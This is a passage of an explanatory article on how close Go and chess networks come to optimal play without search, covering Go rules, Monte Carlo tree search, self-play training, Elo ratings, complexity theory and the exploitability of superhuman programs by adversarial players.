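# Can a Go network play well without looking ahead? The optimal move function and the adversarial games that beat superhuman programs

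## The question, the game and the programs

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, and chance plays no part. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that by January 2017 a later version had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals.

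A Go player can find a move by working out the continuations (Black goes here, White has to answer there, and four moves later Black has the corner) or by recognizing it from the position without looking ahead. Human players mix the two and often cannot tell which they have just done. A modern Go program separates them. A neural network processes the position once and proposes moves, and a search then tries them out. With the search switched off, the program chooses its moves by recognition alone.

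That player can be measured against a definite standard. Go is finite and hides no information, so every position has a best move. Finding it by brute force is infeasible. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10^360 possible games. Every program therefore relies partly on judgement, evaluating positions without playing out every continuation. It is still unclear how well a network can play on judgement alone, and whether one with very good judgement is working out continuations in its layers. These questions became more pressing when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, with simple strategies that lose to human amateurs.

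### The rules

Black moves first. On each turn, a player either places one stone on an empty intersection, called a point, or passes. The board has 361 points. Stones never move once placed, and they leave the board only when captured.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (not diagonally) form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has up to four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the group and remove all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on their next move unless its owner prevents it.

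After placing a stone, a player first removes any opposing stones without liberties, then any of their own that still have none. A player may therefore place a stone where it would have no liberties, provided the move captures opposing stones and so gives it one. Otherwise the move is suicide, which most rule sets forbid.

It follows from these rules that a group with two separate eyes is alive for good, which is the most important fact of Go tactics. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can surround it, fill every outside liberty and then capture it by playing into the eye. If it has two, the opponent would have to fill both at once, because a stone in either one alone is suicide. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead, even though its stones may stay on the board for another hundred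 moves. Sometimes two groups of opposite colours enclose each other and neither has two eyes. The players then race to fill the liberties of each other's group, and a player who miscounts by a single liberty can lose thirty stones.

In a position called a ko, Black captures a single stone and White could then recapture the capturing stone, returning the board to its earlier position. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture because the players could otherwise repeat the captures forever. White must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat large enough that Black has to answer it, and may then recapture because the board has changed. Many rule sets also ban any move that recreates an earlier position. To know which moves are legal, a player or a network therefore needs some of the game's history as well as the current board.

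The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. According to programming notes from the University of Alberta, programs mostly follow the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, usually with suicide forbidden. Under these rules, players can't remove dead stones by agreement, and every stone on the board when the game stops counts as alive. One hopeless enemy stone inside a large territory can therefore keep the empty points there from counting until someone captures it.

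When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before the game begins, in effect free moves. Silver and colleagues gave Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program at the time, four handicap stones, and AlphaGo still won 77 percent of the games.

### The programs

Four programs recur in the research.

- AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and used no human games; it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.
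- Leela Zero is an open-source replication of DeepMind's method that runs on computing time from volunteers, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes it.
- ELF OpenGo is Facebook's replication, the product of about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.
- KataGo is the open-source program of David Wu. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Its networks are public at every stage of training, which makes it a convenient subject for experiments.

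### What the networks take in and put out

A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. A value network takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. AlphaGo had two separate networks for these. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo have a single network whose last layers split into a policy part and a value part. In those programs, "policy network" means the policy part together with everything that feeds it.

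In AlphaGo Zero, the input is a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 cells, each cell holding a 0 or a 1. Eight grids mark the current player's stones now and at each of the seven previous steps, eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last shows whose turn it is. The policy part outputs 362 numbers, one for each point and one for passing. The value part outputs a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). KataGo's network also receives some facts computed from the board, including which groups have only one, two or three liberties and which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a forced chase across the board.

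A Go network has a fixed number of layers, about 80 in the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, so it does the same amount of computing for a position a beginner could handle as for one that would occupy a professional for an hour. No-search play means running the network once and taking the move with the highest probability.

### How the search chooses one move

The programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each branch has three numbers: the prior *P*, the probability that the policy network gave the move; the visit count *N*, the number of times the search has gone down that branch; and *Q*, the average of the values found beneath it. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero in four steps.

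1. Select. Starting from the root, the program walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *U*, seen from the side whose turn it is, where *U* = *c* · *P* · √(total visits to all moves there) / (1 + *N*) and *c* is a constant.
2. Expand and evaluate. The walk ends at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. One pass through the network yields a value for the position and priors for the moves that lead on from it.
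3. Back up. For every move along the path, the program raises *N* by one and works the new value into *Q*.
4. Play. After a set number of walks, the program plays the move at the root with the most visits.

The term *U* is large for moves to which the policy network gives a high prior, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search can still favour a move with a lower prior, as a made-up example shows. Let *c* be 1, and suppose that nine walks have gone through two moves. Move A has prior 0.6, eight visits and an average of 0.10. Move B has prior 0.2, one visit and an average of 0.05. The sum for A is 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.30, and for B it is 0.05 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.35, so the tenth walk goes to B, although A has the higher prior and the better average. If this walk reaches a position worth 0.45, B's average rises to 0.25 and its sum to about 0.46, against 0.31 for A, and the next walk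 goes to B again. If B keeps doing well, it will end up with the most visits. If the tenth walk had reached a bad position instead, the program would have gone back to A after one extra evaluation.

The search tried move B because its prior was 0.2. With a prior of 0.001, it would have taken a very large number of walks to reach that move. This is a weakness of the method, because the network's priors determine which continuations the search looks at early, and the network also evaluates the positions where each walk stops. Adding search therefore does not remove a blind spot in the network. Silver and colleagues note that the moves chosen by Monte Carlo tree search converge on optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but a program playing on a clock can run only a limited number.

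Researchers use visits, the number of evaluations that the search spends on a move, as the measure of how much a program searches. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in training, about 0.4 seconds of work. At a single visit the program has evaluated only the position in front of it, and it plays whatever the policy network prefers. (The "Monte Carlo" in the name is a leftover. Older programs judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, and AlphaGo still mixed such games with its value network. AlphaGo Zero dropped them.)

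### How the programs learn

In self-play a program plays both sides of its games. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, and so with random moves. At every turn it ran a search and stored three things: the position *s*, the share π of the visits that each move had received, and, once the game was over, the winner *z* (+1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move). Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities *p* came closer to π and its value *v* closer to *z*, by reducing

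(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + a small penalty on large weights,

where the sum runs over all moves *a*. The first term is smallest when the value part predicts the winner, and the second when the policy part gives each move the share of visits that the search gave it. If the new network, with search, won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far, it took over and generated the next games. The first run went through 4.9 million games in three days.

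The loop improves play because search with a given network usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training moves the network towards those moves, and search with the improved network then finds better ones still. The network learns to give in one pass an answer that originally took 1,600 passes. Researchers call this amortised search, because the program does the search once, in training, and reuses the result. The network's targets come from a limited search by the current program, in positions from games against itself, so they are not necessarily the best moves.

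KataGo's loop is the same in outline, but it varies the size of the search and gives the network more to predict. The value part of the network needs many games, because each game yields only one result. The policy part needs deep searches, because a shallow search rarely departs from what the network already proposes and so teaches it little. Wu therefore ran a full search of 600 (later 1,000) positions on a quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100 (later 200) on the rest, and recorded only the full-search turns for training. KataGo's network also has to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and what the opponent will reply on the next turn. The program never uses the predicted reply in play, but predicting it speeds up learning. A run without it needed about 1.3 times as much training to reach the same strength. KataGo's training therefore explicitly rewards the network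 for representing at least one future move, which matters for anyone looking for lookahead inside it.

### What Elo measures

Papers on Go programs state playing strength in Elo points. The scale turns a difference between two ratings into an expected share of wins:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings have even chances of winning. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 percent of the time, and one with a 230-point lead, roughly one amateur rank on the Go server KGS, wins about 79 percent. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10, but that would give 62 percent for 200 points, not the 75 percent they state.) Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on who played whom. The AlphaGo Zero team included the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol in its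 calculation because ratings based only on games among its own programs were unrealistically high.

On this scale, the full AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 points with five seconds per move, and its network without search reached 3,055. For a gap of 2,130 points, the formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 210,000 games against the full program, but nobody has tested this by playing that many games. The formula also assumes that a single number can rank all players, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. A single rating therefore can't properly describe a player who has learned to beat one particular opponent but loses to nearly everyone else.

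## The optimal move function of Go

The optimal move function maps every situation in a game to a move that secures the best result possible against perfect play. The proof that Go has such a function is short, but it doesn't give a practical way to find the moves.

### Why a best move always exists

The proof works backwards from the end of the game, so it requires every game to end. The superko rule, which bans recreating an earlier position, guarantees this. Suppose the board has *N* legal positions. Each stone placed must produce a new position, so a game has fewer than *N* placements. At most one pass can come before each placement, and two passes in a row end the game, so no game can last longer than 2*N* turns.

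Let a situation *s* include everything that affects the rest of the game: the stones on the board, whose turn it is, whether the last turn was a pass, and which positions have already occurred. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the situation after move *a*. A finished game has the value +1 if the player whose turn it would be has won, and −1 if that player has lost. (With a komi of 7.5 points there are no draws.) For every other situation, Silver and colleagues give the formula

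*v*\*(*s*) = max over all legal moves *a* of −*v*\*(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the new value is from the opponent's point of view, and the minus sign converts it back to the player's. A player can win if at least one move puts the opponent in a lost situation, and is lost if every move leaves the opponent a win.

The formula defines *v*\* in terms of itself, so the values are worked out from the end of the game by backward induction. The value of a situation at most one turn from the end depends only on finished games, the value of a situation at most two turns from the end depends only on those values, and so on back to the empty board. Passing is always legal, so there is always at least one move to compare. An optimal move is any move that attains the maximum. A player who starts from a won situation and always chooses an optimal move wins, whatever the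 opponent does.

Mathematicians can prove that a winning strategy exists without knowing what it is. In the board game Hex, two players fill cells in turn, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board, and a draw is impossible. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could fill any cell and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra filled cell never puts a player at a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Demaine and Hearn point out in *Algorithmic Combinatorial Game Theory* that nobody has turned this argument into an efficient way to find the winning moves.

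### A game with a shortcut

Backward induction is easy in a small game. In one such game, two players alternately take one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If the pile is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. The formula then gives the other values, one pile size at a time.

| Stones in the pile | Value after taking one | Value after taking two | Value of the pile | Best move |
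|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −1 | – |
| 1 | +1 | – | +1 | take one |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | take two |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | either |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | take one |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | take two |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | either |

All values are from the point of view of the player about to move. With three stones, the player must leave one or two, and the opponent takes them all and wins. With four or five, the player can win by leaving three. With six, the player can only leave four or five, and the opponent wins from either.

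The table suggests that the player should always leave a multiple of three, and this rule works for every pile. If the opponent then takes one stone, the player takes two, and if the opponent takes two, the player takes one. Each pair of turns removes three stones, so the opponent always faces a multiple of three and eventually an empty pile. To find the right move, the player divides the number of stones by three, finds the remainder, and takes that many stones. From 1,000 stones, the player takes one. If there is no remainder, the player is lost whichever move they choose.

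From a pile of 30 stones, a program that plays out every possible continuation must go through 1,346,269 of them. A program that fills in the table needs 30 rows, and one that uses the remainder does a single division. The proof of the remainder rule refers to future turns, but the division does not represent any. All three programs can make exactly the same moves, because a function does not determine the method used to compute it. Even perfect play, therefore, would not show that a player looks ahead. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads a network to a compact rule where one exists.

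### Several best moves, and the history as input

Strictly speaking, Go has many optimal move functions. If five moves preserve a win, all five attain the maximum value, and picking one requires a further rule. The value depends only on who wins, so a move that wins by half a point has the same value as one that wins by thirty.

In a lost situation every legal move is optimal, even a pass, so the function cannot guide White in most handicap games. With four extra stones, Black almost certainly wins with perfect play, so all of White's moves have the value −1. AlphaGo nevertheless won most of its games against Crazy Stone at that handicap. If Black's starting position was winning, AlphaGo could do this only because Crazy Stone made mistakes. The optimal move function does not include the skill of choosing moves that a fallible opponent will answer badly.

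The legal moves under superko also depend on the game's history, so the function needs that history as input as well as the board. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) show in *Combinatorics of Go* that a 2×2 board has only 57 legal positions but allows 386,356,909,593 different games. Pultr and Morris (1984) proved in *Prohibiting repetitions makes playing games substantially harder* that, in games that ban repetition, a player with a won game can't always win it with a strategy that considers only the current position. The player may have to take account of events arbitrarily far back.

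This limits AlphaGo Zero's network, which receives only the last eight boards. Two games can have the same last eight boards but differ in an older position that superko forbids the players to recreate. If the two games require different moves, the network will get at least one of them wrong, however large it is. Long repetitions are rare in ordinary play, so the limit probably weakens the network only slightly.

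A basic ko rule forbids only the immediate recapture, so play can repeat a longer cycle forever. Backward induction then has no final position to start from, and *v*\* is defined only if the rules assign a result to endless games.

### How large a lookup table would be

The crudest way to play Go without looking ahead would be to use a table that lists the best move for each position. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the 19×19 board, about 2.08 × 10^170, and the table would need a row for each. This is roughly 1.2 percent of the 3^361 ways to make each point empty, black or white; the remaining arrangements contain a group without liberties. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store some 10^90 rows. Combining positions that are rotations or reflections of each other would shrink the table by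 a factor of eight at most. The table would also be incomplete, because the best move can depend on the history of the game as well as the current position.

Tromp's count is a good example of a shortcut because the program counted the positions without listing them. It went across the board point by point and tracked only the border between the filled part and the rest: the colours there, which stones still lacked a liberty, and how those stones were connected. Partial boards with the same border can continue in the same ways, so the program counted them together. The work grows exponentially with the side length of the board instead of the number of points, but the count still took more than 250,000 processor-hours.

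Any network must be far smaller than the table. Most functions with this many inputs have no short description, because there are far more such functions than short programs. The optimal move function of Go does have one, since the rules and the formula for *v*\* fit on a page. A short program could apply them but would not finish in any realistic time, so a useful shortcut would have to be fast as well as short.

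### What complexity theory rules out

Whether a game has a fast exact method can depend on small details of its rules. In the Shannon switching game, two players take turns claiming the links of a network. One tries to connect two marked points, and the other tries to separate them. Demaine and Hearn report that this game has a polynomial-time method, one whose number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. If the players claim points instead of links, the game becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its complete problems are the hardest in it. A polynomial-time method for one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all of PSPACE, which hardly any theorists expect.

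There is a stronger result for Go on boards of *n*×*n* points, the form complexity theory uses because it describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, with their basic ko rule. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^*p*(*n*) steps, where *p*(*n*) is a polynomial such as *n*³. "Complete" means that Go belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into a Go position in polynomial time. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution. Go can't have one either, because the translation would then let us solve those problems in polynomial time. Unlike the conclusion about PSPACE, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

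Robson's construction uses kos to store information. Each ko can hold one bit because it has two possible states, depending on who captured last. Marcel Crasmaru built a small example with three kos for *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson*, a mailing-list discussion that Mario Castelán Castro opened in 2018. White's threatened group escapes if White holds the middle ko or both of the outer ones, so the players are in effect fighting over whether a logical formula is true. Larger positions can encode longer formulas, and because the players can retake a ko, a game can run through an exponential number of settings of the kos before it ends.

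Robson's theorem is about determining which player wins, but playing perfectly involves the same problem. Suppose a player can either start a fight over a large group or take a smaller, certain gain elsewhere. Starting the fight is right only if the player can win it, so choosing the right move requires knowing who would win the fight.

The lower bound applies to every method, with or without lookahead. A network with a fixed number of layers does an amount of work roughly proportional to the number of points on the board, which is polynomial, so no such network can play perfectly on boards of all sizes. A search that makes *n*^10 evaluations per move fails for the same reason. Go under a basic ko rule therefore has no quick calculation, like "leave a multiple of three", that is right on every board.

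Most Go programs, however, play under superko, and Hearn explained in a message to the computer-go mailing list that both halves of Robson's proof fail under that rule. Theorists know only that Go with superko is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE and that it can be solved with exponential memory. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved the lower bound in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* without using kos. (Even deciding whether a ladder works is PSPACE-complete on boards of arbitrary size.) So it is very plausible, but unproved, that no polynomial-time method exists under the rules most programs use.

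These results don't establish how hard Go is on the 19×19 board. Demaine and Hearn note that a finite game such as ordinary checkers can in theory be played optimally in constant time, and the same is true of Go on any single board size. That constant might be a millisecond or longer than the age of the universe, and a theorem about growing boards can't determine which. Robson's theorem also doesn't by itself rule out a separate network for each board size, with a number of weights that grows only polynomially. The theorem concerns the running time of a single method that handles all sizes. With separate networks, the time spent finding the weights doesn't count, and those weights could hold information that no fast program could compute. Most theorists doubt that such networks exist for EXPTIME-complete problems, but nobody has proved that they don't.

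The theorem also concerns the hardest positions, which may never come up in a real game. To get the best result from the empty board, a player needs only one good reply to each move the opponent could make in the positions their own play leads to. This is how Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw from the starting position, without having to analyse every other position. Hearn, who tried for some time to settle the complexity of Go under superko, did not think these questions were really relevant to computer Go, which seems right for anyone building a 19×19 program.

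### What is known exactly

The optimal move function is known exactly only for small boards and local problems. In Castelán Castro's discussion, Junyan Xu named two papers that solve Go on small square and rectangular boards. By 2018, people mostly agreed that Black wins by four points on 6×6, but Xu knew of no computer proof. For 7×7 there were only human analyses, the most thorough by the professional Li Zhe in 2015. Nobody knew how many solutions an empty 7×7 board has, whereas an ordinary Go problem usually has one.

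On the full board, computers have proved the answers to many life-and-death problems, in which one side tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines solutions to problems from a well-known collection by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The solvers use a neural network's estimates only to guide a search, which continues until a group is unconditionally alive, meaning the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

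To keep the search manageable, the solvers work out a relevance zone for each won position, which is the part of the board the win depends on. Opposing moves outside the zone can't affect the result, so the solvers can skip them. An earlier method had solved 11 of 106 problems on the 19×19 board. With five minutes for each problem, search with relevance zones solved 68, and a version that reuses the patterns it finds in other positions solved 83.

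In two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues discuss in detail, the solvers found answers that differ from the book's. In one, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solvers found another that also wins. In the other, the solvers' move saves the group but leaves it less territory, so the book counts it as a failure. The solvers tested only for survival, so their proof does not show that this move is best in a whole game.

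The proofs also provide a check on the network's judgement. One problem contains a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays into the empty space to capture stones in return. The network gave White a value of 0.99, almost a certain win, in a position that Black wins. The search eventually corrected the error. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. Their network was small, with only five blocks of layers, so the size of its error is weak evidence about KataGo's networks.

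Solving every local problem exactly is not enough for perfect play on the whole board. Late in a game, living stones often divide the board into separate regions, each simple enough to analyse completely. The players still have to decide which region to move in first, and Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that this problem remains PSPACE-hard as the board grows.

KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board are more reliable than ordinary opinion, but most of their evaluations are unproved. They contain evaluations, based on extensive search, of millions of the board's roughly 10^38 legal positions. The forum post *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version with about 70 percent more data than the 2024 version. The great majority of opening lines previously rated as draws kept that rating, and many inferior moves are now rated as more clearly winning or losing.

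Other evaluations changed considerably, often for moves that had looked close to a draw but a few percentage points worse than the best move. One move that had seemed clearly worse became a possible draw, though a fragile one. Deep in the books, some positions flipped from a win to a loss. The post's writer knew of no major opening line that the new version had refuted. The stability of the main lines is some evidence that they are draws, but both versions depend on KataGo's evaluations, and a blind spot common to both would also leave a wrong evaluation unchanged.

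## How close a network without search comes to optimal play

Nobody can compute the optimal move function on the 19×19 board, so researchers can't check a network's moves against it. They judge closeness in four other ways: agreement with expert moves, value lost per move, win rate against a pool of opponents, and exploitability. A network can look nearly perfect on the first three measures and still have the worst possible exploitability.

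### Four measures

Agreement is the share of positions in which the network's preferred move is the one the expert played. The positions usually come from games between strong players. Agreement is easy to compute because it needs only game records. But experts make mistakes, and when several moves are equally good, the network gets no credit for choosing a different one from the expert. Every position also counts the same, although a single move may decide a game.

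The value lost by a move is the difference between the result the player could have secured before it and the result they can secure after it. With *v*\* and *f* as in the formula for backward induction, a move *a* in situation *s* loses

*v*\*(*s*) + *v*\*(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

The plus sign is there because the second value is the opponent's. An optimal move loses 0, and a move that turns a won game into a lost one loses 2. In practice we have to use a strong program's estimates in place of *v*\*, expressed either as a chance of winning or as points on the board.

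A win rate is the share of games a player wins against a chosen pool of opponents, and an Elo rating summarizes such results. Neither measures how well the player does against unusual opponents outside the pool.

Exploitability compares a player's worst possible result with the fair one. Let *u*(π, σ) be the average result of player π against opponent σ, between −1 and +1, and let *v* be the result that perfect play would secure for π's colour. Then

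exploitability of π = *v* − (minimum over all opponents σ of *u*(π, σ)).

A player who follows the optimal move function has exploitability 0, because no opponent can hold them below *v*. Exploitability depends on the worst average result against any possible opponent, including those nobody has built, so experiments give only a lower bound. If π has the winning colour but wins only 10 percent of its games against some opponent, its average result is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and its exploitability is at least 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8.

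With the winning colour, a player that never varies its moves has an exploitability of either 0 or 2. A beginner and a superhuman program can therefore both score 2, and the practical difference between them is how hard it is to find a winning line. Once an opponent has found one against a network that always plays its first choice, they can win again by repeating the same moves, because the network will give the same replies. To guard against this, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had a chess network choose its first five moves with a little randomness when it played online.

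A network can play almost perfectly in ordinary games and still be highly exploitable. Suppose it has the winning colour and chooses an optimal move in 9,999 of every 10,000 positions that come up in those games, but plays a losing move in the other one. Over 150 of its own moves, it blunders in 1 − 0.9999^150, or about 1.5 percent, of its games. Its average loss is 0.0002 per move, and it wins about 98.5 percent of its games even if every opponent punishes every blunder. But the rate of 1 in 10,000 applies only to positions that ordinary opponents produce. An opponent who can steer the game into one of the bad positions wins every time, so the network's exploitability is 2.

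### Cycles of players

Elo ratings mispredict results when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, a pattern game theorists call non-transitive. If each of the three wins 90 percent of its games against the next, each wins half its games overall. All three then get the same Elo rating, which wrongly predicts even games between every pair.

Go has a cycle of this kind. The adversarial players that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversarial players.

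Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become less common as players become very skilled. They pictured the strategies of a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where there are many ways to play fairly well, each with its own weaknesses, and it narrows again towards perfect play.

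The claim must be true of Go at the tip, since nobody can beat a perfect player who has the winning colour. It is harder to say how near the tip a given program is. Perhaps KataGo is still in the wide part of the spinning top, even though it beats every human in even games. Or perhaps the picture applies only to players who try to play well in general, not to those trained against a single opponent. Either way, a very high rating does not show that a program is safe from cycles.

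### No-search play in Go

In 2014 the strongest Go programs relied on search, and many researchers doubted that any program could learn to tell good moves from bad in a single evaluation. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) trained a 12-layer network to predict the human player's next move, using 27.4 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. The network predicted 55 percent of the moves in games it had not seen. When it played the move it rated most likely, without search, it beat GnuGo, a traditional search program, in 97 percent of games.

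The team also tested smaller networks and one human player. (A filter is a pattern detector that a layer applies at every point of the board.)

| Player | Agreement with the human move | Wins against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
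| Human, 6 dan | 52% (±5.8) | 100% |

Among the networks, small gains in agreement go with large gains in strength. Between 48.0 and 55.2 percent agreement, the share of games lost to GnuGo falls from 38 percent to 3. The human's result is a warning about the measure, though. By agreement alone, the 12-layer network was at least level with a 6-dan player. Yet it won only 11.0 percent of its games against Pachi and 12.5 percent against Fuego, two open-source search programs, when each played 100,000 rollouts per move. (A rollout is a quick, partly random game from the current position to the end.)

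Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, improved on this by training networks to predict the next three moves instead of one. Agreement on the immediate next move rose by only about two percentage points, but the strongest version, darkfores2, won 72.6 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts and held a rank of 3 dan against humans on KGS without any search. The earlier network usually lost to Pachi at that setting, so it must have been well below 3 dan.

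Predicting extra moves accounts for only part of the improvement. At equal size, it raised the win rate against a weaker setting of Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. Tian and Zhu also trained a smaller network with about as many weights as the 2014 network. Against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, it won 43.3 percent of its games, or 55.7 percent when Pachi could not think during its opponent's turns. The 2014 network had won 47.4 percent, so much of the later gain probably came from size. To explain why agreement is such a poor guide, Tian and Zhu suggest that a network may predict most routine moves from local patterns and still miss the one or two critical moves that decide the game.

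AlphaGo's policy network (2016) reached 57 percent agreement after training on human games. Silver and colleagues then trained it further through self-play. Without search, the new version beat the old one in about 80 percent of games and Pachi in 85 percent. But the old version worked better inside the full program. Silver and colleagues attributed this to human players choosing from a more varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more to try.

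In 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network reached a rating of 3,055 without search. That was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had used a network and a large search to beat Fan Hui 5–0 two years earlier. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did but played worse, so better agreement with professionals no longer meant stronger play.

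KataGo's networks were stronger. In 2022 Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the one they attacked played at about the level of a top-100 European player, a group made up of Europe's best amateurs and its few professionals. The same network lost almost every game against the adversarial players.

### No-search play in chess

Newer measurements of play without search come from chess. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights on about 15 billion examples. Each example contained a position, a legal move and the chance of winning that the engine Stockfish 16 estimated for that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It never sets up the position that would follow a move.

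The network can't have managed this by memorizing positions. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4 percent of the 10,000 test puzzles, though only 1.33 percent of the puzzles began from a position in that data.

In fast games on the website Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the higher figure grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The lower figure is the better guide to the distance from strong play. The Stockfish setting that produced the training data was rated 2711 in the same tournament, so the network, rated 412 points lower, would be expected to score about 8.5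 percent against it.

By May 2026 the gap had narrowed a little. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported a network of 191 million weights that treats each square of the board as a separate unit of input. It reached 2374 (±37) with a single pass per move and 2466 (±36) when it evaluated every legal move and chose the best, compared with 2299 for the earlier network on the same scale. With a single pass, it used about one fifty-sixth of the earlier network's computation per move.

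In August 2026 Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve this network by self-play without search. They reasoned that it had learned to imitate a player who searches and should learn to play without searching. Their best version gained 16.6 points (±8.3). In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. They note that they picked this version from many, so luck probably accounts for part of the margin.

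In a more informative control experiment, they trained a copy of the network only on puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a game do not, and a network trained only on puzzles gets no practice at positions without one. Puzzle accuracy therefore has the same weakness as agreement with experts, because both are measured on a mix of positions that differs from the mix in real play.

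Another of their networks had almost exactly the same tournament rating as the original but scored 53 percent against it in 1,000 direct games. The difference is small and may be partly due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a single rating did not fully describe how these players perform against each other.

The original network also did worse the further away the checkmate was. It solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 92.6 percent with mate in three, and 58.0 percent with mate in five. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate, so longer puzzles gave the network more chances to fail. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if each move were no harder to find.

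### What search still adds

Search improved play in all these programs. When Maddison and colleagues added a search with 10,000 rollouts per move to their network, it won 67.6 percent of its games against the network alone. With 100,000 rollouts, it won 86.7 percent. Tian and Zhu's program reached 84.8 percent with only 1,000 rollouts, because its search waited for the network to evaluate each new position before continuing.

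Yamashita (2017), in *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a post to the computer-go mailing list, reports how much the program HiraBot gained by looking further ahead. HiraBot considered the policy network's eight best moves in the current position and its four best at every later step, then judged the final positions with a value network. Against the policy network's first choice, it won 55.8 percent of games when looking one move ahead, 70.1 percent at two moves, 89.6 percent at four, and 96.3 percent at six, which took about one second per move. Most of the benefit came from working out replies. The small gain from looking one move ahead suggests that the value network judged the resulting position hardly better than the policy network judged the move itself.

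Ruoss and colleagues rated two chess programs of the AlphaGo Zero type in the same tournament as their own network:

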